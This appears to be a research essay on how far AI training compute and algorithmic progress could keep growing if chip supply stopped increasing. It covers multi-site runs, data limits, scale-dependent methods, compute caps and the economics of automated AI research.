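The speed-up is also uncertain. Nvidia's paper studies accuracy and gives no speed for the full run. On Nvidia's GB300 chips, FP4 does its part of the work three times as fast as FP8, so the whole run doubles in speed only if that part previously took three quarters of the time. On the GB200, where FP4 is only twice as fast, the whole run can't quite double in speed.

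It's also easy to count the same gain twice, as better precision and as better utilisation. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) measures utilisation by dividing the speed of FP4 training by the chip's peak speed in BF16, and notes that the result can exceed 100%.

### Several sites and other people's chips

A training run on half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 would have used about 870,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the size of xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre. Most developers would have to spread a run that large over several sites, which Epoch AI mentions as one way to keep training compute growing once runs can't get any longer. Chips normally combine their adjustments to the model after every step, and this takes longer between cities because the connections are slower than those inside a building. Either the chips wait, which lowers utilisation, or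 the sites combine their results less often, which can make training less effective. Training across sites is better seen as a requirement for using a larger share of the chips than as a separate gain.

A developer could also use chips that now belong to, or work for, somebody else. At the end of 2025 the five largest developers used these amounts, according to Epoch AI:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 |
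|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | 0.62 million |

Together they had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone, and all the chips then running in the world provided seven to nine times as much. Relatively few owners would have to agree to a deal, since Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute.

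AI developers sometimes rent chips from rivals. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone added about a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But pooling chips creates no new compute, so a joint run by all five developers would take chips away from four companies' own models and customers. That seems unlikely without a merger or government backing. A 3.5-fold increase is also only ten months of growth at 4.5-fold a year.

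### How long could the growth last?

A rough example shows what these gains add up to without pooling. A developer with OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 that used 10% of it for four months at 30% utilisation would use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The numbers in the middle column of the table are purely illustrative, and the right-hand column repeats the calculation with more cautious ones, starting from a seven-month run.

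| | Illustrative case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chips | 10% to 50%: 5× | 10% to 30%: 3× |
| Length of the run | 4 to 12 months: 3× | 7 to 11 months: 1.6× |
| Precision | half as many bits: 2× | no net gain: 1× |
| Utilisation | 30% to 39%: 1.3× | 30% to 39%: 1.3× |
| Total | 39× | 6× |
| Years of growth at 4.5× a year | 2.4 | 1.2 |

In the illustrative case, the developer could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP without adding any chips. Using the two slopes discussed earlier, the extra compute would add 24 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute, or 15 points at 4 per unit. For comparison, GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

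A developer can use each of these factors only once. After it has trained a model on half its chips for a year, it can't train the next one on five times as many chips for three times as long. Hardware growth, by contrast, compounds each year. If hardware stopped growing, training compute could follow the old trend for one to two and a half years and would then level off.

If chip production stayed flat, the stock of chips would roughly double over the same period, and growth in the illustrative case would last about three years instead of 2.4. If chip designs alone stopped improving, growth could continue longer, provided buyers kept paying for more chips.

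### What the larger run would take away

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. A run on half of the fleet would therefore use all of the R&D chips for a year, leaving none for the experiments that produce better algorithms unless the company took chips away from paying customers. The cautious case leaves 20% of the fleet for experiments, which seems more plausible for a company that plans to develop another model.

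Training data would also have to grow. A developer who keeps the Chinchilla balance between model size and data would need about six times the tokens to use 39 times the compute. A balanced run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have about 2 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, so a run 39 times larger would need roughly 250 trillion tokens. The full training plan for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, one of the models in the FP4 tests by Agrusa and colleagues, uses 25 trillion.

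Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Cunningham and colleagues cite several papers that describe a lack of high-quality data as a possible bottleneck, and one that predicts no bottleneck because most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as additional data.

The refitted Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of how much a complete lack of new data would limit the gains from extra compute. If the developer trained on the same 40 trillion tokens and put all of the extra compute into a larger model, the predicted loss would match that of a balanced run with about 15 times the original compute, so more than half of the 39-fold increase would be wasted. This estimate extrapolates the law far beyond the models it was fitted to. The model would also be 39 times as large instead of six times, so each answer would take correspondingly more compute to produce.

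Going through the same text several times should do better than that, though a model learns less from text it has already seen. A developer can also have an existing model write new text, called *synthetic data*, but this takes compute too. Generating a token takes a third as much calculation as training on it, so text from a model of the same size adds about a third to the total. It adds more than that in chip time because inference has lower utilisation than training. Denain and Wu list synthetic data among the current uses of the other 90% of OpenAI's R&D budget, so the developer would need back some of the chips it had just moved to the final run.

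Finally, chips break. Most failures only interrupt a run, but interruptions get more frequent as the number of machines grows. Sevilla and colleagues cite Meta's logbook for OPT, a 2022 language model. Meta's engineers couldn't keep training going for more than one or two days at a time on 128 machines. At the same failure rate per machine, a run on 100,000 machines would stop every two to four minutes. Runs on that scale therefore need far more reliable machines, or software that carries on without the broken ones. Restarts also waste computing time at much smaller scales. In the Beam report, the slow warm-up after each restart lowers average utilisation from 21% to 18%, a loss of one seventh.

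Permanent chip failures would also limit the increase, because no new chips would be available to replace the broken ones. At an illustrative failure rate of 5% a year, the developer would lose about 12% of its fleet over 2.4 years, and the 39-fold increase would shrink to about 34-fold. At 10% a year, it would shrink to about 30-fold.

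## Would algorithms keep improving if training runs stopped growing?

Once a developer has no spare capacity left on its existing chips, its training runs stop growing, and further progress has to come from better methods. Published estimates suggest that methods have been improving fast enough to make up for much of the lost growth. But nearly all of these estimates come from years when training runs were also growing, and some methods bring large gains only in large runs. Part of the apparent algorithmic progress may therefore be a benefit of more compute, and that part would stop if training runs stopped growing.

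### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Suppose developers needed 9 × 10²³ FLOP to reach a certain test score last year and need 3 × 10²³ this year. This year's methods then have a *compute-equivalent gain* of 3, the factor by which they cut the compute needed for the same performance. These methods include everything except compute: the model's design, the training procedure and the training data. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" because "algorithmic progress" makes it easy to forget the data.

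The cleanest way to measure a gain is to train the same model with and without the new method. That gets expensive for large models, so most researchers estimate gains from models that companies have already released. Some choose a level of performance and track how the least compute needed to reach it changes over time. But very few models reach exactly the same level, so one odd pair can ruin the estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, which compounds to 244-million-fold in a year.

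The alternative is to fit a formula to many models at once, for example:

performance = a + b × ln(training compute) + c × (release date in years)

A model gains b points from each additional unit of log compute and c points from coming out a year later with the same compute. A year of better methods therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(c/b), which would be about 5.8 if b = 4 and c = 7.

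A formula like this leaves out differences in skill between developers at any given date. Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, has argued that this can bias the result in either direction. Anson Ho, who writes for Epoch AI and led one of the best-known studies, accepts that the growth rate it estimated might be up to nine times too high.

### Why the estimates range from 3-fold to 20-fold

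That study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that pre-training became about three times as efficient each year, a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker got a similar result in 2025. The paper that introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) put the yearly gain at sixfold, and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put it at twentyfold. In early 2026, Ho's best guess was tenfold for the whole training process. The table uses the figures Epoch AI gives.

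| Estimate | Covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 20× | 2–200× |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2–50× |

Cunningham and colleagues quote the second estimate as 3.5-fold and describe it as covering the entire training process. The ranges are so wide that the difference hardly matters, and none of the five estimates clearly contradicts the others.

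Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of method. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold improvement with their main approach, but tenfold and twentyfold with two alternatives. The studies also differ in coverage. The 2024 study leaves out post-training, and the later ones capture it only partly because developers publish little about how much compute they spend on it. Progress may also have sped up when developers turned to reasoning training.

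The highest estimates also measure something a little different. Scher measured how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Developers who are catching up can train on the output of the larger model that reached that level first. Epoch AI points out that this reduces the compute needed for old capabilities without making better ones possible at the same maximum compute. If all training runs stopped growing, the leading developers would have no larger model to learn from.

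Tenfold algorithmic progress a year is consistent with the recent growth of about 15 ECI points a year if the lower slope of 4 points per unit of log compute is right. With the higher slope of 6.5, algorithms alone would account for all 15 points. That would make sense only if the compute used to train the best models had barely grown, which was roughly true between GPT-4 and o3.

Comparing two OpenAI models comes closer to showing what would happen if training runs stopped growing. gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but scores far higher on the MMLU exam. Epoch AI calculates that methods improved two- to fivefold a year, based on how scores rise with compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. However, other training runs grew enormously during those five years, and researchers could use what they learned from them.

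### How much of the progress is better data?

Ho finds his own estimate hard to believe when he compares actual models. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so tenfold progress a year would make its methods almost a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two models have different designs, but the differences don't look nearly large enough to explain such a factor.

The researcher Beren Millidge thinks most of the gain came from better data. Early developers trained on raw web pages. Developers now filter and rewrite the text, choose the mixture of data carefully and add synthetic data for the tasks they care about. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had annual revenue of over $1 billion by 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs.

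Millidge's explanation fits the recent past well, because capabilities kept improving while the training compute of the best models grew little. But Ho isn't convinced that it can explain the whole gain, since some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data still found very fast progress.

If Millidge is right, a halt would slow progress less, because a developer can improve its data without a larger training run. Some of the gains might still depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites a paper which found that filtering data improves small training runs, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Filtering would then be more useful to a developer with little compute, and a data method can work better in a small test than in a large run.

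### Methods that work better at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to specific methods. The team includes all three people who wrote "Meek Models". It later revised the paper, substantially lowering several numbers, and the figures below come from the revised version unless otherwise stated.

The team began with *ablations*, experiments that swap one component of a model for an older one and measure the damage. It used a *Transformer*, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. Each variant trained until its loss reached 5.3, and the team compared the compute they needed. Most of the improvements turned out to be small:

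- Normalising the numbers that enter each layer, instead of those that leave it, gave a gain of 1.87.
- A better *optimiser*, the rule for adjusting the parameters, gave 1.67.
- A newer way of representing the order of words gave 1.44.
- A newer mathematical function inside the layers gave 1.17.
- Changing the schedule for the size of the adjustments made less than 5% difference.

The gains also overlap. Before the Transformer, the leading design for language models was the *LSTM*, which reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the step from the LSTM to an early Transformer, predicts that a modern Transformer needs 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but in the experiment it needed 7.9 times less. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an old component hurts performance more in a modern model than in its original one, and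 that ablations therefore exaggerate the value of its replacement.

The size of this overlap is uncertain. For four improvements made after 2017, multiplying their separate gains gives a combined gain of 3.55. The team measured 1.33 by comparing curves fitted to many runs, but 2.7 by comparing individual runs. Both are far below 22,000. Even with estimates from other papers for methods the team didn't test, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100.

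The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes, up to 20.5 million parameters for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. The four newer improvements showed no such pattern, and as compute grew, early and modern Transformers improved at nearly the same rate.

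A small difference in how quickly methods improve with compute can produce an enormous gain at scale. Suppose an old and a new method perform equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP. If compute grows by a factor of x, the old method's reducible loss is proportional to x^−0.10 and the new method's to x^−0.15. (These exponents are made up for simple arithmetic.) To match the new method, the old one needs its compute to grow by a factor of x^1.5, so the compute-equivalent gain is x^0.5. This gain rises to 10 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, 100 at 10¹⁹ and 10,000 at 10²³ without any further discoveries.

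Gundlach and colleagues call such methods *scale-dependent*. They identify one other, a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any additional compute on a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022 with the Chinchilla law, which calls for model size and data to grow equally. The older advice works well at the scale where Kaplan's team tested it but gets worse as compute grows, so the correction helps more in larger runs. The calculation assumes developers followed each recommendation while it was current, but for most models nobody knows whether they did.

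The team extrapolated both changes to about 10²² FLOP, which it takes as the typical compute of notable models in 2023. Its two versions give these results:

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer against LSTM at 2017 compute | 91× | 77× |
| From LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan's advice, at 2023 compute | 725× | 352× |
| From Kaplan's advice to Chinchilla, at 2023 compute | 3.7× | 3.7× |
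| Total gain at 2023 compute | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. In the revised version, 352 × 3.7 is about 1,300, and ln 1,300 is 88% of ln 3,360. The other methods together contribute a factor of only about 2.6.

On this account, most of the measured progress came from running two ideas at ever larger scale, and the rate of progress depends on the point of comparison. In the first version, a series of modern Transformers trained with ever more compute improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't improve relative to slightly simpler Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two. An estimate that measures progress against an old method can therefore show rapid algorithmic progress in years when no new algorithms are invented.

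Forethought, a research organisation, uses figures from the first version of the paper by Gundlach's team to estimate progress at fixed compute. Algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 while compute was growing, but at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP they would have become only 155 times as efficient, or 1.9-fold a year. That would add 2.5 to 4 ECI points a year, compared with the 14 to 16 that the best models have been gaining. Gundlach's team also mentions a lower figure in that version, about 20-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP over a decade, or 1.35-fold a year.

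Most of the progress at constant compute also comes from a single advance, the Transformer. The other methods contributed a factor of 2.6 in the revised paper, or only about 17% a year over the six years from 2017 to 2023.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest LSTM runs in the first version used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the results for 2023 extrapolate the measured trend to about 100,000 times more compute. Other evidence supports the first part of that extrapolation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compared published translation systems from 2017. A Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as a rival trained with 7.7 × 10¹⁹. A larger Transformer trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP roughly matched another rival trained with 1.2 × 10²¹. These comparisons give gains of roughly 20-fold and 50-fold, not far from the 77-fold gain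 that Gundlach's team extrapolates for 2017. Nobody has made a similar check at 10²² FLOP, because nobody trains LSTMs that large.

Poor settings could also explain part of the gap. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that similar work on LSTMs might have made them scale better. Their experiments also leave out post-training and rely on rough estimates from other papers for the effect of data. Epoch AI thinks scale dependence and better data are important parts of the explanation, but doubts that either fully fits the numbers.

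Sanderson and colleagues experimented on models similar to GPT-2, the largest with about 165 million parameters. Three methods that work at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5: layer normalisation, FlashAttention and a newer way of representing word order. FlashAttention arranges the calculations so that chips spend less time moving data. Gundlach's team notes that this saves time without reducing the number of operations. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would value the time saved just as much as a cut in operations.

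Methods that Sanderson's team classed as compute-dependent made the smaller of the two models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), the team's summary of the research, attributes perhaps 99% of all past gains to compute-dependent methods. That figure is a rough judgement based mostly on a survey of other papers, but it agrees with Gundlach's result.

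### The dispute over mixture-of-experts models

The two teams disagree about an important method, the *mixture-of-experts* model. Many of its layers consist of separate parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model can therefore have far more parameters without more calculation per token.

Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test mixture-of-experts properly on tiny models, so they relied on other papers and assumed a twofold gain at every scale. Sanderson's team classes the method as compute-dependent. In a model with few parameters, the experts can't specialise much, and the overhead of sending tokens to the right ones may outweigh the benefit. The team bases its estimate of a sevenfold gain on Google's Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times as fast as a standard model that used the same compute per token.

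Forethought cites two further studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. The gain is 7 at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These estimates of the effect's size conflict, since the larger gain appears at the smaller scale, but both studies contradict the assumption of a constant gain. If the true gain at 2023 compute is 7, the share of progress that depended on scale rises from 88% to about 97%.

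So the original paper's assumption is probably wrong, but correcting it strengthens the paper's conclusion. In the revised version, Gundlach's team acknowledges that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might be scale-dependent, but leaves them out because they came after 2023.

### Would researchers change direction?

Cunningham and colleagues use a toy model to show how completely algorithms could depend on compute:

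C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose capability is C = T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. The smaller of A and T then limits what algorithms can contribute. With A = 10 and T = 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. If researchers raise A to 1,000 while compute stays at 10, capability remains 100 because the smaller value is still 10. The better algorithms help only once compute grows. At T = 100, they give a capability of 100 × 100 = 10,000, while the old ones would give 100 × 10 = 1,000.

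If A and T had both risen from 10 to 100, capability would have risen 100-fold, and an analyst might credit half of that (on a logarithmic scale) to algorithms. But if compute had stayed at 10, better algorithms would have added nothing. Historical data alone can't show whether the real world resembles this model, because compute grew the whole time.

The same paper responds that researchers developed methods for large training runs because they expected runs to grow. If compute stopped growing, they would look for methods that work at the scale they have. Gundlach's team may therefore have found small gains at small scale only because few people were trying to improve small models.

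The NanoGPT speedrun is a rough test of whether algorithms keep improving on fixed hardware. Volunteers compete to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The contest began in May 2024 with a time of 45 minutes. The record fell to about 12 minutes by late October and to just under 3 minutes in January 2025, a 15-fold improvement in eight months. Progress was much slower over the rest of 2025.

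Some of the speed-up came from faster code, and the contestants started from a program that nobody had tuned for speed. They also only had to reach a target loss on one dataset, which is a much narrower goal than building a more capable model. But at least one technique developed for the contest, the optimiser Muon, later helped the Chinese company Moonshot AI train its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.

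Longer records show slower but steady progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They attribute a lower estimate for small-scale training, 1.5-fold a year, to Gundlach's team. In image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year, according to a 2020 study that Gundlach and colleagues cite. These small-scale gains are real, but they all also benefited from ideas that other researchers developed with more compute.

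A halt would also freeze training runs at today's size, far above the 10¹⁸ FLOP in Forethought's comparison. All the methods that work at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would remain available, and the Transformer would keep its full advantage over the LSTM. Forethought suggests thinking of each level of compute as opening a new pool of possible improvements, which researchers then gradually explore. Researchers have had more than a decade to explore the pool at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but only a year or two to explore the one at the current frontier.

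The history of reasoning models suggests that it can take a while to find the algorithmic improvements possible at a given scale. The reinforcement learning used to train these models would probably have been useless on GPT-2, because it needs a model that sometimes finds the right answer by itself. GPT-4 reached a suitable scale in March 2023, but no one released a reasoning model until OpenAI did in September 2024, a year and a half later. If other discoveries of this size are possible at today's scale, progress could stay fast for several years after compute stopped growing. But those discoveries would presumably run out, and without more compute no new ones would become possible.

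Epoch AI doubts that large improvements of this kind are easy to find, because if they were, researchers would already have found them. This objection is fair for old, small-scale methods but weaker for methods that have only recently become possible to test.

How fast researchers could explore would also depend on how much compute they had left for experiments. Josephson reports an objection from Tom Davidson, an AI forecaster, that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that leading developers' "small" experiments now run on dozens or hundreds of H100s, a lot of compute by the standards of a few years ago. Developers would still have those chips after a halt.

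### Would a cap on training runs hold?

Some proposals would halt the growth of training runs by law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/500 of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. The paper projects that the compute needed for a given capability will fall by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit would gradually stop working. It therefore also proposes a ban on research into better algorithms, while acknowledging that such a ban is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

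Forethought argues that scale dependence weakens the case for the research ban. If most past algorithmic progress needed growing compute, progress would slow under a cap, and the cap alone would work for longer. The table shows how long it would be before a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match Grok 4 at different rates of progress.

| Yearly gain at the capped scale | Basis | Years to match Grok 4 |
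|---|---|---|
| 10× | Ho's best guess for recent progress | 2.7 |
| 3× | Assumed in the treaty proposal | 5.7 |
| 1.9× | Forethought's comparison at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10 |
| 1.35× | First version of Gundlach's paper, at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 21 |

The last two rows probably make the cap look too effective, because 10²⁴ FLOP is a million times more compute than 10¹⁸. The comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b is a better guide, because GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, just under a third of the proposed limit. The two- to fivefold yearly progress at that scale implies that a capped run would match Grok 4 in four to nine years. Under a treaty, progress would probably be towards the slower end of the two- to fivefold range or below it, because researchers could no longer carry over methods from ever larger runs. They could still learn from the large models that existed before the treaty, unless it restricted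 those too.

Sanderson and colleagues draw a different policy conclusion from similar evidence. They accept that hardware limits would slow the largest breakthroughs, but they cite their 3.5-fold gain on small models as proof that some progress would continue, and they want governments to monitor algorithmic research as well. How much this continued progress matters depends on the purpose of the cap. On a logarithmic scale, a 3.5-fold gain would undo only about a fifth of the 500-fold reduction, so a treaty meant to gain five years could still succeed. But a steady series of such gains would eventually defeat a permanent cap, however slowly they arrived.

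Scale dependence is a bigger problem for the reverse policy of letting compute grow while holding back research. AI 2040, another proposal that Forethought discusses, would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while trying to slow algorithmic progress. But larger runs make scale-dependent methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 at today's scale, so researchers wouldn't need much skill to notice the improvement.

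## Could research continue without more compute for experiments?

Researchers find better algorithms mostly by trying things out, and every trial needs chips. A halt in hardware growth would therefore limit experiments as well as training runs, which would slow progress even for methods that work equally well at every scale. The size of the slowdown would depend on how quickly good ideas run out and whether more researchers, human or AI, could make up for the missing experiments.

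### Progress with a fixed amount of research

Economists often describe innovation with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research effort. Suppose for now that experimental compute is the only kind of effort that matters.

The exponent λ accounts for overlap between experiments. If λ is 1, doubling the number of experiments doubles progress. If λ is lower, progress less than doubles. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always raises A by the same percentage. If β is 1, it always adds the same absolute amount to A, which is a smaller percentage as A grows.

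If E stops growing, the equation has a simple solution. Starting from A = 1 and an initial growth rate g, efficiency after t years is

A = (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

The table uses a starting rate of ln 3, which corresponds to threefold progress a year. All the values are illustrative.

| Years after the halt | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | Earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4× | 2.1× | 1.8× | 3× |
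| 3 | 7.0× | 4.3× | 2.8× | 27× |
| 5 | 14× | 6.5× | 3.5× | 243× |

Progress slows in all three cases but doesn't stop. With β = 1, algorithmic efficiency roughly doubles in year one but grows by only a third in year three. The total 4.3-fold gain over three years would add 6 to 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), depending on which of the two slopes is right, compared with 13 to 21 points on the earlier trend. A developer that also moved half its experimental compute to a larger training run would see only a 2.6-fold gain.

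β can be roughly estimated from the past growth of research. For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, β times its growth rate must equal λ times the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes β equal to λ. If experiments never duplicate each other, both are 1. If there is enough duplication that λ is 0.5, β is also 0.5, and the slowdown would be milder.

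The NanoGPT speedrun, the training contest on eight H100s, gives a more optimistic figure. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated the work behind the contest's records by interviewing two leading contributors and asking a language model to judge the rest. Each 1% speed-up took around 16 hours of work, and this hardly changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. That implies a β close to 0, so a constant research effort would keep producing exponential progress.

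METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and there are other reasons not to apply it to frontier research. A speedrun entry trains in under two minutes, so testing an idea takes little compute. The two contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR notes that researchers working on a frontier model may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before they can measure the effect of a new pre-training method. Three of the six records METR examined closely also drew on published research, which used other people's time and chips.

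### Can more researchers replace experiments?

If developers couldn't get more experimental compute, they could still hire more people or use AI systems as researchers. To see how much this would help, economists use a *CES production function*, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". It combines experimental compute E and research labour L into a single amount of research effort R:

R = [γ × E^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

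The weight γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually quote the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, the two inputs are *substitutes*, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1, they are *complements*, like cooks and ovens. Extra cooks help for a while, but eventually the number of ovens limits how much they can cook.

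When labour and compute are complements, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and research effort R can't rise above γ^(1/ρ) × E however many researchers there are. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour and the same compute, if both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

| ρ | σ | 10× labour | 100× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
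| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 1,000× | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 7.7× | 109× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

One estimate puts σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI has used that figure to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop AI systems from accelerating AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which presents and responds to that argument, reports that estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. The corresponding ceilings range from about 2 to 100.

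Extra labour can still help after a halt, even if the ceiling on research effort is low. If R replaces E in the idea-production equation, and β and λ are both 1, an unlimited supply of researchers at ρ = −0.4 would make algorithms about 20 times as efficient in three years, not far below the 27 times on the old trend. But after five years the gain would be 32 times, compared with 243 on the old trend, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort stayed at its ceiling.

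AI systems that do research also need chips. With a fixed number of chips, a developer can run more of these systems only by taking chips from other uses or by reducing the compute each system needs.

### What developers' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to a price change by shifting strongly towards the cheaper input, the two inputs are probably substitutes. If each company keeps its costs as low as possible, the relationship is

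ln(compute per employee) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Fitting this equation gave σ = 2.58, meaning that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. On this evidence, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and clever researchers could do without more chips.

Whitfill and Wu also considered that progress could depend on the number of experiments near the frontier's scale, since researchers may need larger experiments as frontier models grow. They measured this number by dividing research compute by training compute. A unit of compute became cheaper over the decade, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because training runs grew so much. Companies nevertheless kept paying for these experiments. With training compute included in the equation, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes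 no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that additional researchers contribute nothing without additional experiments.

If labour and compute are substitutes, AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips could keep accelerating AI progress as long as λ is greater than β. If the two are complements, progress could keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion in AI progress.

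Their data can't settle the matter. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute the companies used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in that year is almost the reverse, with final training runs getting only about a tenth of R&D compute. The error wouldn't matter if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, because the constant would absorb it, but the true ratio has probably changed. Assuming a fixed ratio also means assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which is the quantity the second version is meant to study. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

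The first estimate is fragile too. It falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, if the sample starts in 2020. It falls to 0.89 if the price of compute is calculated differently. That is slightly inside the range for complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe the result as qualitatively similar. They also point out that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed σ, but σ changed completely. This counts somewhat against easy substitution, but it doesn't make the second estimate trustworthy.

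### The case for an explosion on fixed chips

Some researchers think AI progress could speed up even without new hardware. In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems find better algorithms, which make them better at research, so progress accelerates. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen once AI could do every task in AI research.

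They illustrate the idea with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and the following doublings come faster still. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. In general, progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the last one, and slows down if it takes more.

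Eth and Davidson express this as a return to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the notation above, r corresponds to λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and AI does all the research. Epoch AI's central estimates of r were 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson raised their best guess to between 1 and 4 to account for other kinds of improvement, such as better post-training.

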